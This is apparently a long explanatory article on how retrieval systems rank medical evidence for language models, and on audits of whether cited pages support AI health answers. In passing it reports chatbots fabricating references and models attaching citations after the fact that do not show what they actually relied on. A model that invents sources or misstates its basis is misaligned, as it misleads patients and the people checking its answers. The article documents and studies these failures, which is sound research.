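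The final score is r² × T, where r is a study's reliability and T is its fit. Suppose someone asks whether their father, who has pancreatic cancer, should take enzyme capsules. To use invented scores, a randomised trial in people with a different pancreatic disease might have a reliability of 8 and a fit of 0.5, which gives 32. An observational study of people with pancreatic cancer might have a reliability of 6 and a fit of 0.9, which gives 32.4, so it ranks just ahead. Squaring r makes reliability count for more than fit, so a study with twice the reliability of another needs only a quarter of the fit to tie with it.

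### Four studies against one

The filter in step 3 is the riskiest part. It codes support for a claim as 1 and opposition as 0, then measures heterogeneity, meaning how much the studies disagree beyond what chance would explain. It uses a standard formula from meta-analysis, the DerSimonian–Laird estimate:

heterogeneity = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

Here k is the number of studies, and w is each study's weight, which is 1 divided by its variance (a measure of how uncertain its result is). Q is the sum of each study's weight times its squared distance from the weighted average. If the formula gives a negative value, it counts as zero.

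In a real meta-analysis, a large trial has a smaller variance than a small one and so gets more weight. Sun and colleagues assume the same variance for every article, because most of the articles don't report the figures needed to calculate it. Suppose that variance is 0.1, so each weight is 10, and that four studies support a claim and one opposes it. The average is 0.8, and the sum goes as follows:

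Q = 10 × (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) = 8

heterogeneity = (8 − 4) / (50 − 500/50) = 4/40 = 0.1

The software then removes each study in turn and recalculates heterogeneity. Without the dissenting study, the other four agree completely and heterogeneity falls to 0. Removing one of the supporting studies instead raises it to 0.15. The software drops a study if removing it lowers heterogeneity by more than a set limit, unless the study's reliability score is above a cut-off. The dissenting study accounts for all the heterogeneity, so the software keeps it only if its reliability score is above the cut-off.

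When the variances are equal, the formula reduces to the ordinary variance of the votes minus the assumed variance. Removing a study from the smaller side makes the remaining votes more alike, while removing one from the larger side makes them less alike, so only studies in the minority are at risk of being removed.

| Studies for and against | If one minority study goes | If one majority study goes |
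|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | Heterogeneity falls by 100% | Rises by 50% |
| 3 and 2 | Falls by 25% | Rises by 17% |
| 2 and 2 | No change | No change |

In some cases, the filter keeps studies that a strict vote would remove. When the studies split three to two, both sides can remain if the limit is above 25%. With a variance of 0.1, one disagreeing study among ten or more produces no measured heterogeneity, so the filter has nothing to reduce. On a multiple-choice question, the software treats each option as a separate claim, and the published algorithm keeps an article that passes for any option.

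The four supporting studies could be observational studies of a supplement, and the outlier a large randomised trial that found no benefit. The four may agree only because they share a flaw, such as healthier people choosing to take the supplement, in which case the trial differs because it is right. The trial would get extra points for its design, so the exemption for reliable studies would probably protect it if the cut-off is sensible and the model reads the methods correctly. The weaker studies would not need the exemption because they agree with the majority.

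Using real variances wouldn't fix this. The trial would count for more in the average, but heterogeneity would still fall to zero once the trial was removed. Meta-analysts usually treat disagreement as a reason to widen the margin of error and look for an explanation, such as a different dose. If the filter drops the trial, the answering model receives four studies that agree and no sign that anyone found otherwise. Models already give too much weight to repeated claims, so the answer would be even more one-sided.

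### What META-RAG gained

Sun and colleagues report that META-RAG improved accuracy by up to 11.4 points. The largest gain came from Llama-3.0-8B, a small model, on questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The model scored 44.0% with META-RAG, 32.6% with articles retrieved by similarity and then shuffled, and 38.7% with no articles. The gain over using no articles was therefore 5.3 points.

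Even that smaller figure favors META-RAG, because the researchers gave the model one, two, three or four articles and reported the best result. With two articles, META-RAG scored 38.0%, slightly below the model's score with no articles. The test used at most 300 questions, so each score has a margin of error of at least 5 points either way. The 32.6% may also be wrong, because the paper lists the same four scores for shuffled articles on MedQA and on a second set of questions, which looks like a copying error.

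A larger test used 5,000 MedQA questions and five sizes of another model, Qwen-2.5. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | No articles | Shuffled articles | Model's own ranking | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.6% | 23.8% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 30.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.6% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
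| 14 billion | 58.4% | 56.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

Models of every size did worse with shuffled articles than with none, and letting the model choose its own articles didn't help either. META-RAG turned that loss into a gain of about 2 points for the two largest models. It made almost no difference to two of the others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 4 points lower than it did without search. The strongest argument for ranking by evidence is therefore that it prevents some of the harm a poor search does.

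Sun and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time, using Llama on MedQA. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability scores, to 38.7% without the conflict filter, and to 34.7% without the check on patient fit. The margins of error are again wide, but the results suggest that finding studies of the right kind of patient matters at least as much as finding strong studies.

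Better models may benefit less. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may gain nothing if it already answers over 90% of the questions correctly, as they say GPT-4o-mini does. Testing old models is a common weakness in this field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 11,628 reports and finds that the models they evaluate are falling further behind current ones.

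### A learned penalty for weaker evidence

META-RAG's designers chose its points by hand. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, instead had software learn how much each grade of evidence should count. Their method, BETR (Bayesian Evidence Tier Reranking), is part of a question-answering system for sports rehabilitation. The score is a sum:

score = a × relevance + grade adjustment

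The team graded every document from A to E by reading its abstract. The software then learned from 983 questions, for which the team already had a list of passages that supported the right answer. It compared a supporting passage with one that wasn't on the list, and adjusted its numbers to make the supporting passage more likely to rank higher:

probability = σ(a × difference in relevance + difference in grade adjustment)

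The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two rules limit what the software can learn. A lower grade can never get a better adjustment than a higher one, however noisy the data. The adjustments also start at zero and move away from it only as far as the data justify, which is the "Bayesian" part. The learned value of a was 1.035, and these were the adjustments:

| Grade | Type of document | Adjustment |
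|---|---|---|
| A | Guidelines and expert consensus | 0 |
| B | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | −0.129 |
| C | Randomised trials | −0.258 |
| D | Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time | −0.386 |
| E | Other research | −0.515 |

A guideline passage with a relevance of 1.0 scores 1.035. A cohort study ranks below it at a relevance of 1.3, with a score of 0.959, but above it at 1.5, with a score of 1.166. To outrank a guideline, a cohort study's relevance must be about 0.37 higher, whatever the guideline's score. These relevance scores have no upper limit, so a close enough match can always outrank a passage with a higher evidence grade. A close match can't always do so when software multiplies similarity by a publisher's reliability prior.

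On 327 new questions, 36.2% of the supporting passages in the top 12 came from grades A and B when the software ranked by relevance alone, compared with 41.8% with hand-set penalties and 47.3% with BETR. The software ranked a supporting passage above another passage 52.3% of the time with relevance alone, 58.6% with hand-set penalties and 64.1% with BETR. Zhang, Song and colleagues conclude that learning the penalties from data works better than setting them by hand.

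The learned numbers don't fully support that conclusion. They are evenly spaced, as were the hand-set penalties that BETR beat, so BETR's advantage must come from the size of the steps. A designer could also find that size by trying a few values, and a hand-set penalty of about 0.124 per grade would produce almost the same ranking as BETR.

The better ranking hardly changed the answers. When the team removed BETR, coverage of the key facts fell from 0.830 to 0.822, and the match with the patient, treatment and outcome in the question fell from 0.788 to 0.768. One likely reason is that the system also searches grade A documents separately, so guidelines reach the candidate list even without BETR. Removing the part that organises studies by patient, treatment and outcome lowered the same two scores further, to 0.774 and 0.701, so patient fit mattered more than evidence grade in this system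 too.

Designers also disagree about the order of the grades. BETR puts expert consensus at the top, together with guidelines. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026) describes a psychiatry system that rates an article's quality and its relevance to the patient. That system puts consensus in the lowest of five levels, so the same document could rank first in one system and last in the other. Both choices are defensible, because a consensus statement may summarise dozens of trials or only the panel's opinions.

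### Training a model to search for stronger evidence

*Med-R3* (Lu, Liang et al., 2025) uses evidence grades to train a model, but not to rank documents when the model answers questions. During training, the model writes its own searches as it works through a medical question. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, labels each document found from 1 (a systematic review) to 6 (expert opinion). The model's reward includes 7 minus the label, averaged across the documents. A search that returns a systematic review, a cohort study and an opinion piece, labelled 1, 3 and 6, scores (6 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 3.7. The model is also rewarded for correct answers and for using what it retrieves. Over many attempts, it learns to write searches that return stronger evidence.

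The quality reward had a small effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.0% across nine tests after the full training and 54.2% when Lu and colleagues left out that reward. Leaving out the reward for using retrieved material lowered the average slightly more, to 53.7%.

Lu and colleagues also tested their model on HealthBench, whose questions are closer to what patients ask than exam questions are. It scored 41.0%, compared with 38.1% for a version trained with a general-purpose search method. The gap was wider on American exam questions, at 68.6% against 62.5%. DeepSeek-V3 both labelled the evidence during training and marked the final answers, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both the training and the scores.

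This kind of average discourages searches that return case reports, which may be the only evidence on a rare disease. But the model scored 45.8% on one test of rare-disease diagnosis, compared with 34.7% for the general-purpose method, so the reward doesn't seem to have ruined its performance there.

### Checking web pages against research

Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG by Prioritizing Topical Relevance*, do rank ordinary web pages. Their software finds ten relevant sentences in PubMed Central, a free archive of research articles, and a language model turns them into a reference answer of about 64 words. The software then compares every web page with that answer:

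accuracy = 0.65 × agreement + 0.35 × similarity

score = 0.45 × topical relevance + 0.55 × accuracy

Agreement is another model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the page supports the reference answer. As an example with invented inputs, suppose a page claims that 5G antennas cause COVID-19, and the reference answer is that they don't. With a relevance of 0.9, an agreement of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8, the page scores 0.345 for accuracy and about 0.59 overall. A page debunking the claim, with a relevance of 0.7, an agreement of 0.9 and the same similarity, scores 0.865 for accuracy and about 0.79 overall. The false page still gets most of the points for similarity because it covers the same subject in much the same words.

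Upadhyay and Viviani tested the method on the 2020 TREC collection of COVID-19 news and on another set of health pages. On a measure from 0 to 1 that combines relevance and credibility, their best version scored 0.272 for the top ten TREC results, compared with 0.205 for keyword search and 0.246 for the best earlier system. Results on the other set were similar. But the researchers used assessors' credibility ratings as a stand-in for accuracy, and many of the harmful pages in TREC's 2021 collection had looked credible to assessors. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the method found more pages with the right answer.

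The method also depends on the reference answer, which can be flawed, as the researchers' own example shows. For the question about 5G, the software retrieved mostly articles about telecommunications, plus a survey of people's reasons for avoiding vaccination. The survey found no statistically significant difference in how people rated those reasons, but the model cited it to support the statement that no statistically significant evidence links 5G to COVID-19. The statement is correct, but the survey didn't test it. On a question the model couldn't already answer correctly, a similar misreading could push accurate pages down the ranking.

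Upadhyay and Viviani acknowledge that their score only approximates accuracy. It also does not account for the strength of the research, so a sentence from a small pilot study can influence the reference answer as much as one from a systematic review.

### Why study type isn't enough

A label such as "randomised trial" doesn't show whether the researchers ran the trial well. A trial that lost half its patients gets the same BETR grade as one that followed everyone, a limitation that Zhang, Song and colleagues acknowledge. META-RAG has a model check the methods to try to address this, so it matters whether models can judge the quality of evidence.

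*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 publicly downloadable models could grade the evidence behind short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and adding eight worked examples to the prompt didn't help. A simple statistical program that used the models' internal activity graded about 47% of claims correctly, but it relied largely on wording and failed when the claims came from a different grading system.

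This was a harder task than META-RAG's, because the models were given a one-sentence claim without the study behind it. Most of the correct grades also came from an automatic rating of single trials, which a doctor might struggle to guess from one sentence. The result is a good reason not to ask a model how strong the evidence for a statement is based on the statement alone. It is less informative about how well a model would do if it were also given the paper's methods section.

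Exam questions also make the ranking easier than it would be in a real assistant. They describe the patient in detail, which the fit check needs, and list the possible answers, which the conflict filter turns into claims. A search for "pancreatic cancer diet" includes neither, so the assistant would have to guess the patient's situation and write the claims itself before META-RAG's later steps could begin. The process is also slow, since the filter alone needs 75 separate judgements for 15 articles and five possible answers.

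### When the best evidence is weak

A ranking shows which study is strongest, but the strongest study may still be poor. The AI Overview on ginger for migraine, for example, relied on small, old trials. Ranking by evidence could have put the same trials first and produced an equally overconfident answer. There is no better evidence on many everyday questions about food, supplements and home remedies.

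Models often fail to reach the same conclusions as systematic reviewers, even when given the same studies. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models were given the studies that the reviewers had used and asked whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time. Accuracy fell as the certainty of the evidence fell, and it was lowest when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain.

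DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study, read by itself, supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41.2% of the time when none did. It can happen that no study supports the conclusion when several trials each report a benefit but the reviewers judge them all too flawed to trust. Counting the studies that support each answer can't produce the right one in such a case, and META-RAG's filter would have no disagreement to act on. Polzak and colleagues also told the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence before answering, but the problem remained.

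Newer models may be too reluctant to choose a conclusion when studies conflict. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions with about four research abstracts each. For 780 of the questions, the abstracts truly conflicted, and experts had chosen the better-supported conclusion, for example by preferring a randomised trial to preliminary work. The models agreed with the experts only 4.1% to 33.9% of the time, even after the researchers told them that the studies conflicted and how to handle the conflict. In 69.2% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model didn't commit to a main conclusion.

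That hesitation is sometimes reasonable. For some of the questions, the experts had to choose between conflicting studies in rats, and a patient might be better served by hearing that nobody knows. But a model that hedges when a good trial contradicts weak studies, and sounds sure when all the studies are weak, isn't adjusting its confidence to the evidence.

Models do better when the studies don't address the question. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' test, six of the eight models correctly withheld an answer over 95% of the time, so an assistant could probably learn to report that it found nothing relevant. Weak evidence needs a different safeguard, because the studies seem to answer the question. If a guideline panel has graded the evidence, the software could pass that grade to the model with the text and require matching wording, such as "may help" for low certainty. For ginger and migraine,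 the software would first have to find a panel that had assessed the question.

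## Do the cited pages support the answers, and are cited answers more accurate?

The cited pages often don't support the answers. In a September 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, linked pages supported only about half of the statements they were attached to. Overviews with better support were no more accurate than the rest, and those without links were about as accurate as those with them. Sources still matter, because experiments that change what a model retrieves also change its accuracy, sometimes for the worse.

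### Four tests of a citation

Peng and Feng ask whether a source exists, supports the claim and is good enough for the purpose. A fourth question is whether the claim is true. The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others. The links in these examples are invented, except the one to the peanut guideline.

| Statement | Link | Exists? | Supports the statement? | Good enough? | Is the statement true? |
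|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people with pancreatic cancer need enzyme capsules | A hospital page on visiting hours | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Many people with pancreatic cancer need enzyme capsules | A made-up journal article | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat | A wellness blog with the same advice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High-risk babies shouldn't eat peanut before age three | The American guideline from 2000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

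A parent who followed the peanut link in 2001 would have found a current guideline from a respected body. The guideline would have been a good enough source at the time, but its advice was wrong.

Chatbots can also do well on one measure of their references and badly on another. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, put six questions about surgical conditions and operations to nine chatbots in August 2025 and examined the 1,249 references they gave. About 34% of Grok 3's references were fabricated or irrelevant, but clinicians rated its genuine ones 4.28 out of 5 for quality. ChatGPT-5 fabricated only about 2%, but its references had the lowest average quality, 2.39, partly because it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. The version of ChatGPT-5 that reasons before answering fabricated none and averaged about 4.5. The team didn't report whether the references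 supported the answers.

### How often the links support AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues checked whether the linked pages supported the Overviews. They treated each paragraph or bullet point in an Overview as one statement, because Google attaches links at that level. A model called HallOumi then compared the factual sentences in each statement with the pages linked to it. A statement passed if the pages supported at least half of those sentences.

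| Result | Statements | Share of all 24,060 |
|---|---|---|
| A linked page supported it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| No linked page supported it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Unclear, because a linked page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual statement with no link | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The first two rows contain the 12,175 statements that the researchers could check. The cited pages supported 47.1% of them. One unsupported statement was in an Overview that answered a parent's question about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

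HallOumi was stricter than people were. Two coders checked 100 statements by hand, and HallOumi recognised 76.1% of those they judged supported and 90.9% of those they judged unsupported. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for a test with known error rates, in which sensitivity is the first of those two figures and specificity is the second:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

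corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 0.567

So the best estimate is that linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be between 45% and 69%.

The unreadable pages add some uncertainty. Agnoli and colleagues excluded a statement only when the pages they could read did not support it, so the exclusions overstate Google's support rate only if most of the excluded statements lacked support. Before the correction, the rate would be 39% if none of them had support and 56% if all of them did.

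Some statements also have no link. With these included and the corrected rate applied, a reader who followed every link could confirm between 35% and 48% of the factual statements in an average Overview. The rest might still be true, but the reader would have to check other sources.

### Why another audit found far fewer failures

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews and found 11.0% unsupported. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were ones on which the cited pages conflicted. In the health category, 5.2% of claims were unsupported, though the health claims came from only 74 Overviews.

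| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Realistic health conversations, typically 31 words long | Trending searches, mostly under six words |
| What they checked | A whole paragraph or bullet point | One fact at a time |
| Pages that could support it | Only those linked to that statement | Any page the Overview cited |
| Statements with no link | Left out of the support rate | Included |
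| Judge | HallOumi, stricter than people | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, occasionally more lenient than people |

The rule about which pages count as support could make a large difference. Suppose an Overview recommends enzyme capsules and links that advice to a page on weight loss that never mentions them. Further down, it links to a hospital page that does recommend them. Xu and colleagues would count the advice as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues would not. Agnoli's stricter rule reflects what a reader finds after clicking the link for that advice, while Xu's looser rule is a better test of whether Google's model made the advice up.

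Harder questions probably explain part of the gap too. In Agnoli and colleagues' data, support fell from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex, a drop too small to explain much. But they also cite an evaluation by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, which found 67% of statements supported on other questions. Both evaluations used the same judge, so the 20-point difference must have another cause, such as the questions or changes in Google's product. Nobody has applied both methods to the same Overviews, so the size of each effect is unknown.

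Xu and colleagues' figure could also be off in either direction. They didn't read social media posts or videos, and many of the unsupported claims were in Overviews that cited them. If those posts and videos supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The software that split Overviews into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample, and nobody checked whether the cited pages supported those facts.

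### Earlier audits of chatbots

Before these audits, the best-known measurement of whether cited sources support a model's answers came from a program called SourceCheckup. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* to test seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

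Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses, perhaps because the search found no good page for some questions. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly over half of the responses were fully supported.

SourceCheckup uses a language model as its judge. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that four of the five models in that version made up a significant share of their web addresses, while the one that searched the web did not. Searching therefore largely solved the problem of made-up sources, but the sources still didn't always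 support the answer.

In a 2026 audit, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, then assessed both the answers and the references. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, meaning they could plausibly steer someone towards an ineffective treatment or harm, and that 19.6% were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Their references averaged 40% for completeness, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

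That audit gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get bad advice today, because the researchers designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation and ran the test in February 2025. Peng and Feng also warn against applying the results to routine use.

### How accurate are the Overviews?

Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy with the marking criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. An answer gains points for content it should include, such as an explanation that antibiotics don't treat viruses, and loses points for content it should avoid, such as advice to take a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. GPT-4.1 did the marking. On a sample of physician-graded answers, its marks matched the physicians' marks slightly more closely than the physicians' marks matched each other.

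The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, so the scores don't mean that most of what they told people was false. The physicians had written their criteria for longer answers than Google's, which averaged 283 words, so some of the omissions are due to the shorter format.

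The specific errors are more worrying. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained one. For example, an answer might recommend blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check for factual errors missed many of these claims, since 93.4% of the Overviews it covered passed. The Overviews did better on emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions, but that still leaves about 21 where they did not.

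The 22.2% applies only to questions where physicians had anticipated an error. Across all the Overviews the researchers graded, the rate is about 13%. That is a minimum, because an Overview could also contain a mistake the physicians had not listed.

### Does better support go with better answers?

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well an Overview's statements were supported and how it scored for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), although they had expected well-supported Overviews to score higher. Among short, single questions, the correlation was 0.06, which is statistically significant but tiny.

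The correlation could be low even if sources matter. The support check covers only what an Overview includes, but Overviews lost most of their points for what they left out. A short answer can match its sources and still omit the symptom that should send someone to hospital. The measurement is also noisy. The average Overview had only three or four statements that HallOumi could check, and HallOumi misjudged about a fifth of the statements in the hand-checked sample. Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero.

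Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%, but the two groups answered different kinds of question. High-risk questions were the most likely to get an uncited Overview, and they also scored highest. This was mainly because they include emergencies, where advice to get help quickly earns many points whether or not the model used a source. The uncited Overviews therefore had an advantage that could hide a benefit of citing sources.

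Cited answers were also at a disadvantage because they more often dealt with complex questions, and answers to those scored lower than answers to the simplest ones. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how far apart the scores of cited and uncited answers would be if citations made no difference.

| Difference taken into account | Expected lead for uncited Overviews | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|
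| Risk level | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Complexity | −2.3 points | 1.2 points |

The uncited Overviews did about 3 points worse than expected after adjusting for risk, which suggests that citing helps a little, but about 3 or 4 points better than expected after adjusting for complexity, which suggests the opposite. A proper analysis would adjust for both at once, along with question length. Even the raw comparison has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, because there were only 320 uncited Overviews. The raw scores rule out a very large benefit from citing, but they are equally consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

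Google may have retrieved pages for an Overview that shows no links, so comparing cited and uncited Overviews tests the effect of displaying sources more than the effect of using them.

### Three explanations and an experiment

Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations for the missing relationship, and more than one could be right:

- The pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so an answer that follows them closely isn't necessarily correct.
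- Google's model, Gemini, may answer mostly from its training, so the pages hardly affect what it writes.
- Google may write the answer first and find matching pages afterwards, so the links don't show what the model used.

They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations and that they would need to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. Swapping the sources would also help. If Gemini answers from training, replacing the pages it reads would change very little. If poor pages are the problem, better ones should raise its accuracy. If the links are added after the answer is written, replacing the linked pages would change the links but not the text.

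Outside researchers can't switch off retrieval in AI Overviews, but they can sometimes compare answers before and after a new source appears. After the MS Society published a page on the two progressive forms of multiple sclerosis, the mistaken Overview became correct. This is a single case, and Google may have changed something else at the same time, but it suggests that Overviews don't come from training alone.

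### The same models with and without retrieval

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) tested seven other language models with and without search results in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, later published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used 150 yes-or-no questions from the TREC health misinformation contests, and the models answered about 80% correctly from training alone. Adding search results improved the smaller models' accuracy by up to 30%, bringing even the smallest close to the best.

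Their results for search engines help explain why stronger models gain less. Only 50% to 70% of search results gave the right answer, mostly because many pages gave no clear answer. Among pages that did, 80% to 90% were right. Based on Amirshahi's experiment with harmful pages, that is close to the accuracy pages would need, about 85%, for GPT-4.1 to benefit from reading a single one. A model that already does well has little to gain from pages that are no more reliable than it is.

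The most detailed comparison is by Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model 100 real patients' questions and 100 exam-style cases, with and without passages from a medical collection. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages, the citations and the answers. With the passages, the share of responses that the experts judged factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

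Poor retrieval caused much of the problem. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained anything a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 passages did. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer included some of that material. In another case, GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited exists and used that dose but didn't examine its safety, so checking only that the source existed would have missed the error.

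The experts also listed 1,924 facts that adequate answers should contain. The next table shows the percentage of these facts that each model included, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

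Answers became more complete when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. When the search missed the evidence, the models left out facts that they had included when answering without search. An assistant can therefore omit correct advice because none of the pages it found mention it. This would be hard to notice, because every remaining sentence could have a good citation.

Statements that cited relevant passages were also somewhat more accurate. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, the stronger model (97.1% and 95.2%). Gemini may be a stronger model than either.

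Kim and colleagues then improved the retrieval by having the model reason about each question before searching, and by filtering out passages that looked irrelevant. They tested this on 1,278 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
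|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Every model did better with improved retrieval than with ordinary retrieval, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than it had with no retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what such collections contain, so irrelevant passages can only distract them. They expect retrieval to be more useful for recent guidelines, local protocols and a patient's own records, which their tests hardly covered. The passages also came from a fixed collection, so the results may not apply to a product that searches the web several times.

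Retrieval can improve the citations while making the answers less accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* describes a test on 100 consumer questions about eye health, using a collection of about 70,000 documents. With retrieval, health professionals' average rating for how well the answers attributed their evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, but their average rating for accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23.

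### The same models with different sources

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, came closer to changing only the sources. They asked three versions of Perplexity 130 neurology questions, first with the whole web available and then with only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists rated the answers without knowing which was which.

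| Perplexity model | Correct with the whole web | Correct with the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Every model did better with the restricted sources, so the models used what they retrieved. In the two stronger models, most of the gain came from partly right answers becoming correct, and the share of wrong answers barely changed.

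The test favoured the restricted search because the researchers had based the questions on the academy's guidelines, so the two sites almost certainly contained the answers. Nobody could guarantee that for a question typed into Google. About half of the questions described a patient and required the model to apply several recommendations, so it couldn't answer those by copying a sentence. Even so, the gain of 8 to 18 points shows what the right sources can add when someone already knows where to look.

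The same study also shows that a model's accuracy can depend on its sources even when its citations don't predict which answers are right. Agnoli and colleagues' correlation is therefore weak evidence that sources don't matter. Masanneck and colleagues checked whether the kinds of source an answer cited predicted its quality. For the weakest model, answers that cited a news site, blog or general health portal had half the odds of a better rating. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the researchers found no significant relationship, yet changing that model's sources raised its share of correct answers from 81% to 89%.

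### Finding out whether a model used its sources

It is harder to test whether a model used the cited page for a single answer. A model might recommend enzyme capsules because it read a hospital page or because it learned about them in training, and the text and link would be the same either way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model already has its answer and attaches a document that agrees with it.

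One way to detect whether a model relies on a document is to change the document. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first recorded a model's answer to a factual question with no passage. They then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, or a copy edited to give a different answer, such as Rome instead of Paris. With the edited passage, a small Llama model switched to the new answer on 63.7% of 113 questions and kept its original answer on 31.0%. With an unrelated passage of the same length, it gave the alternative answer only 7.1% of the time, so the switches came mainly from the edited passage's content rather than the extra text.

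The proportion depends heavily on the questions. On another set, the same model followed the edited passage about 94% of the time. A single figure for how much a model relies on its sources would be misleading, so a developer of a health assistant would need to run the test on health questions.

The researchers also looked for signs of reliance inside the model. They compared its internal activity on the edited passage with its activity on the original, and used the size of the difference to separate cases where the model followed the passage from cases where it kept its own answer. On the first set of questions, this measure scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, which removes parts of the input and measures how the answer changes, scored 0.87.

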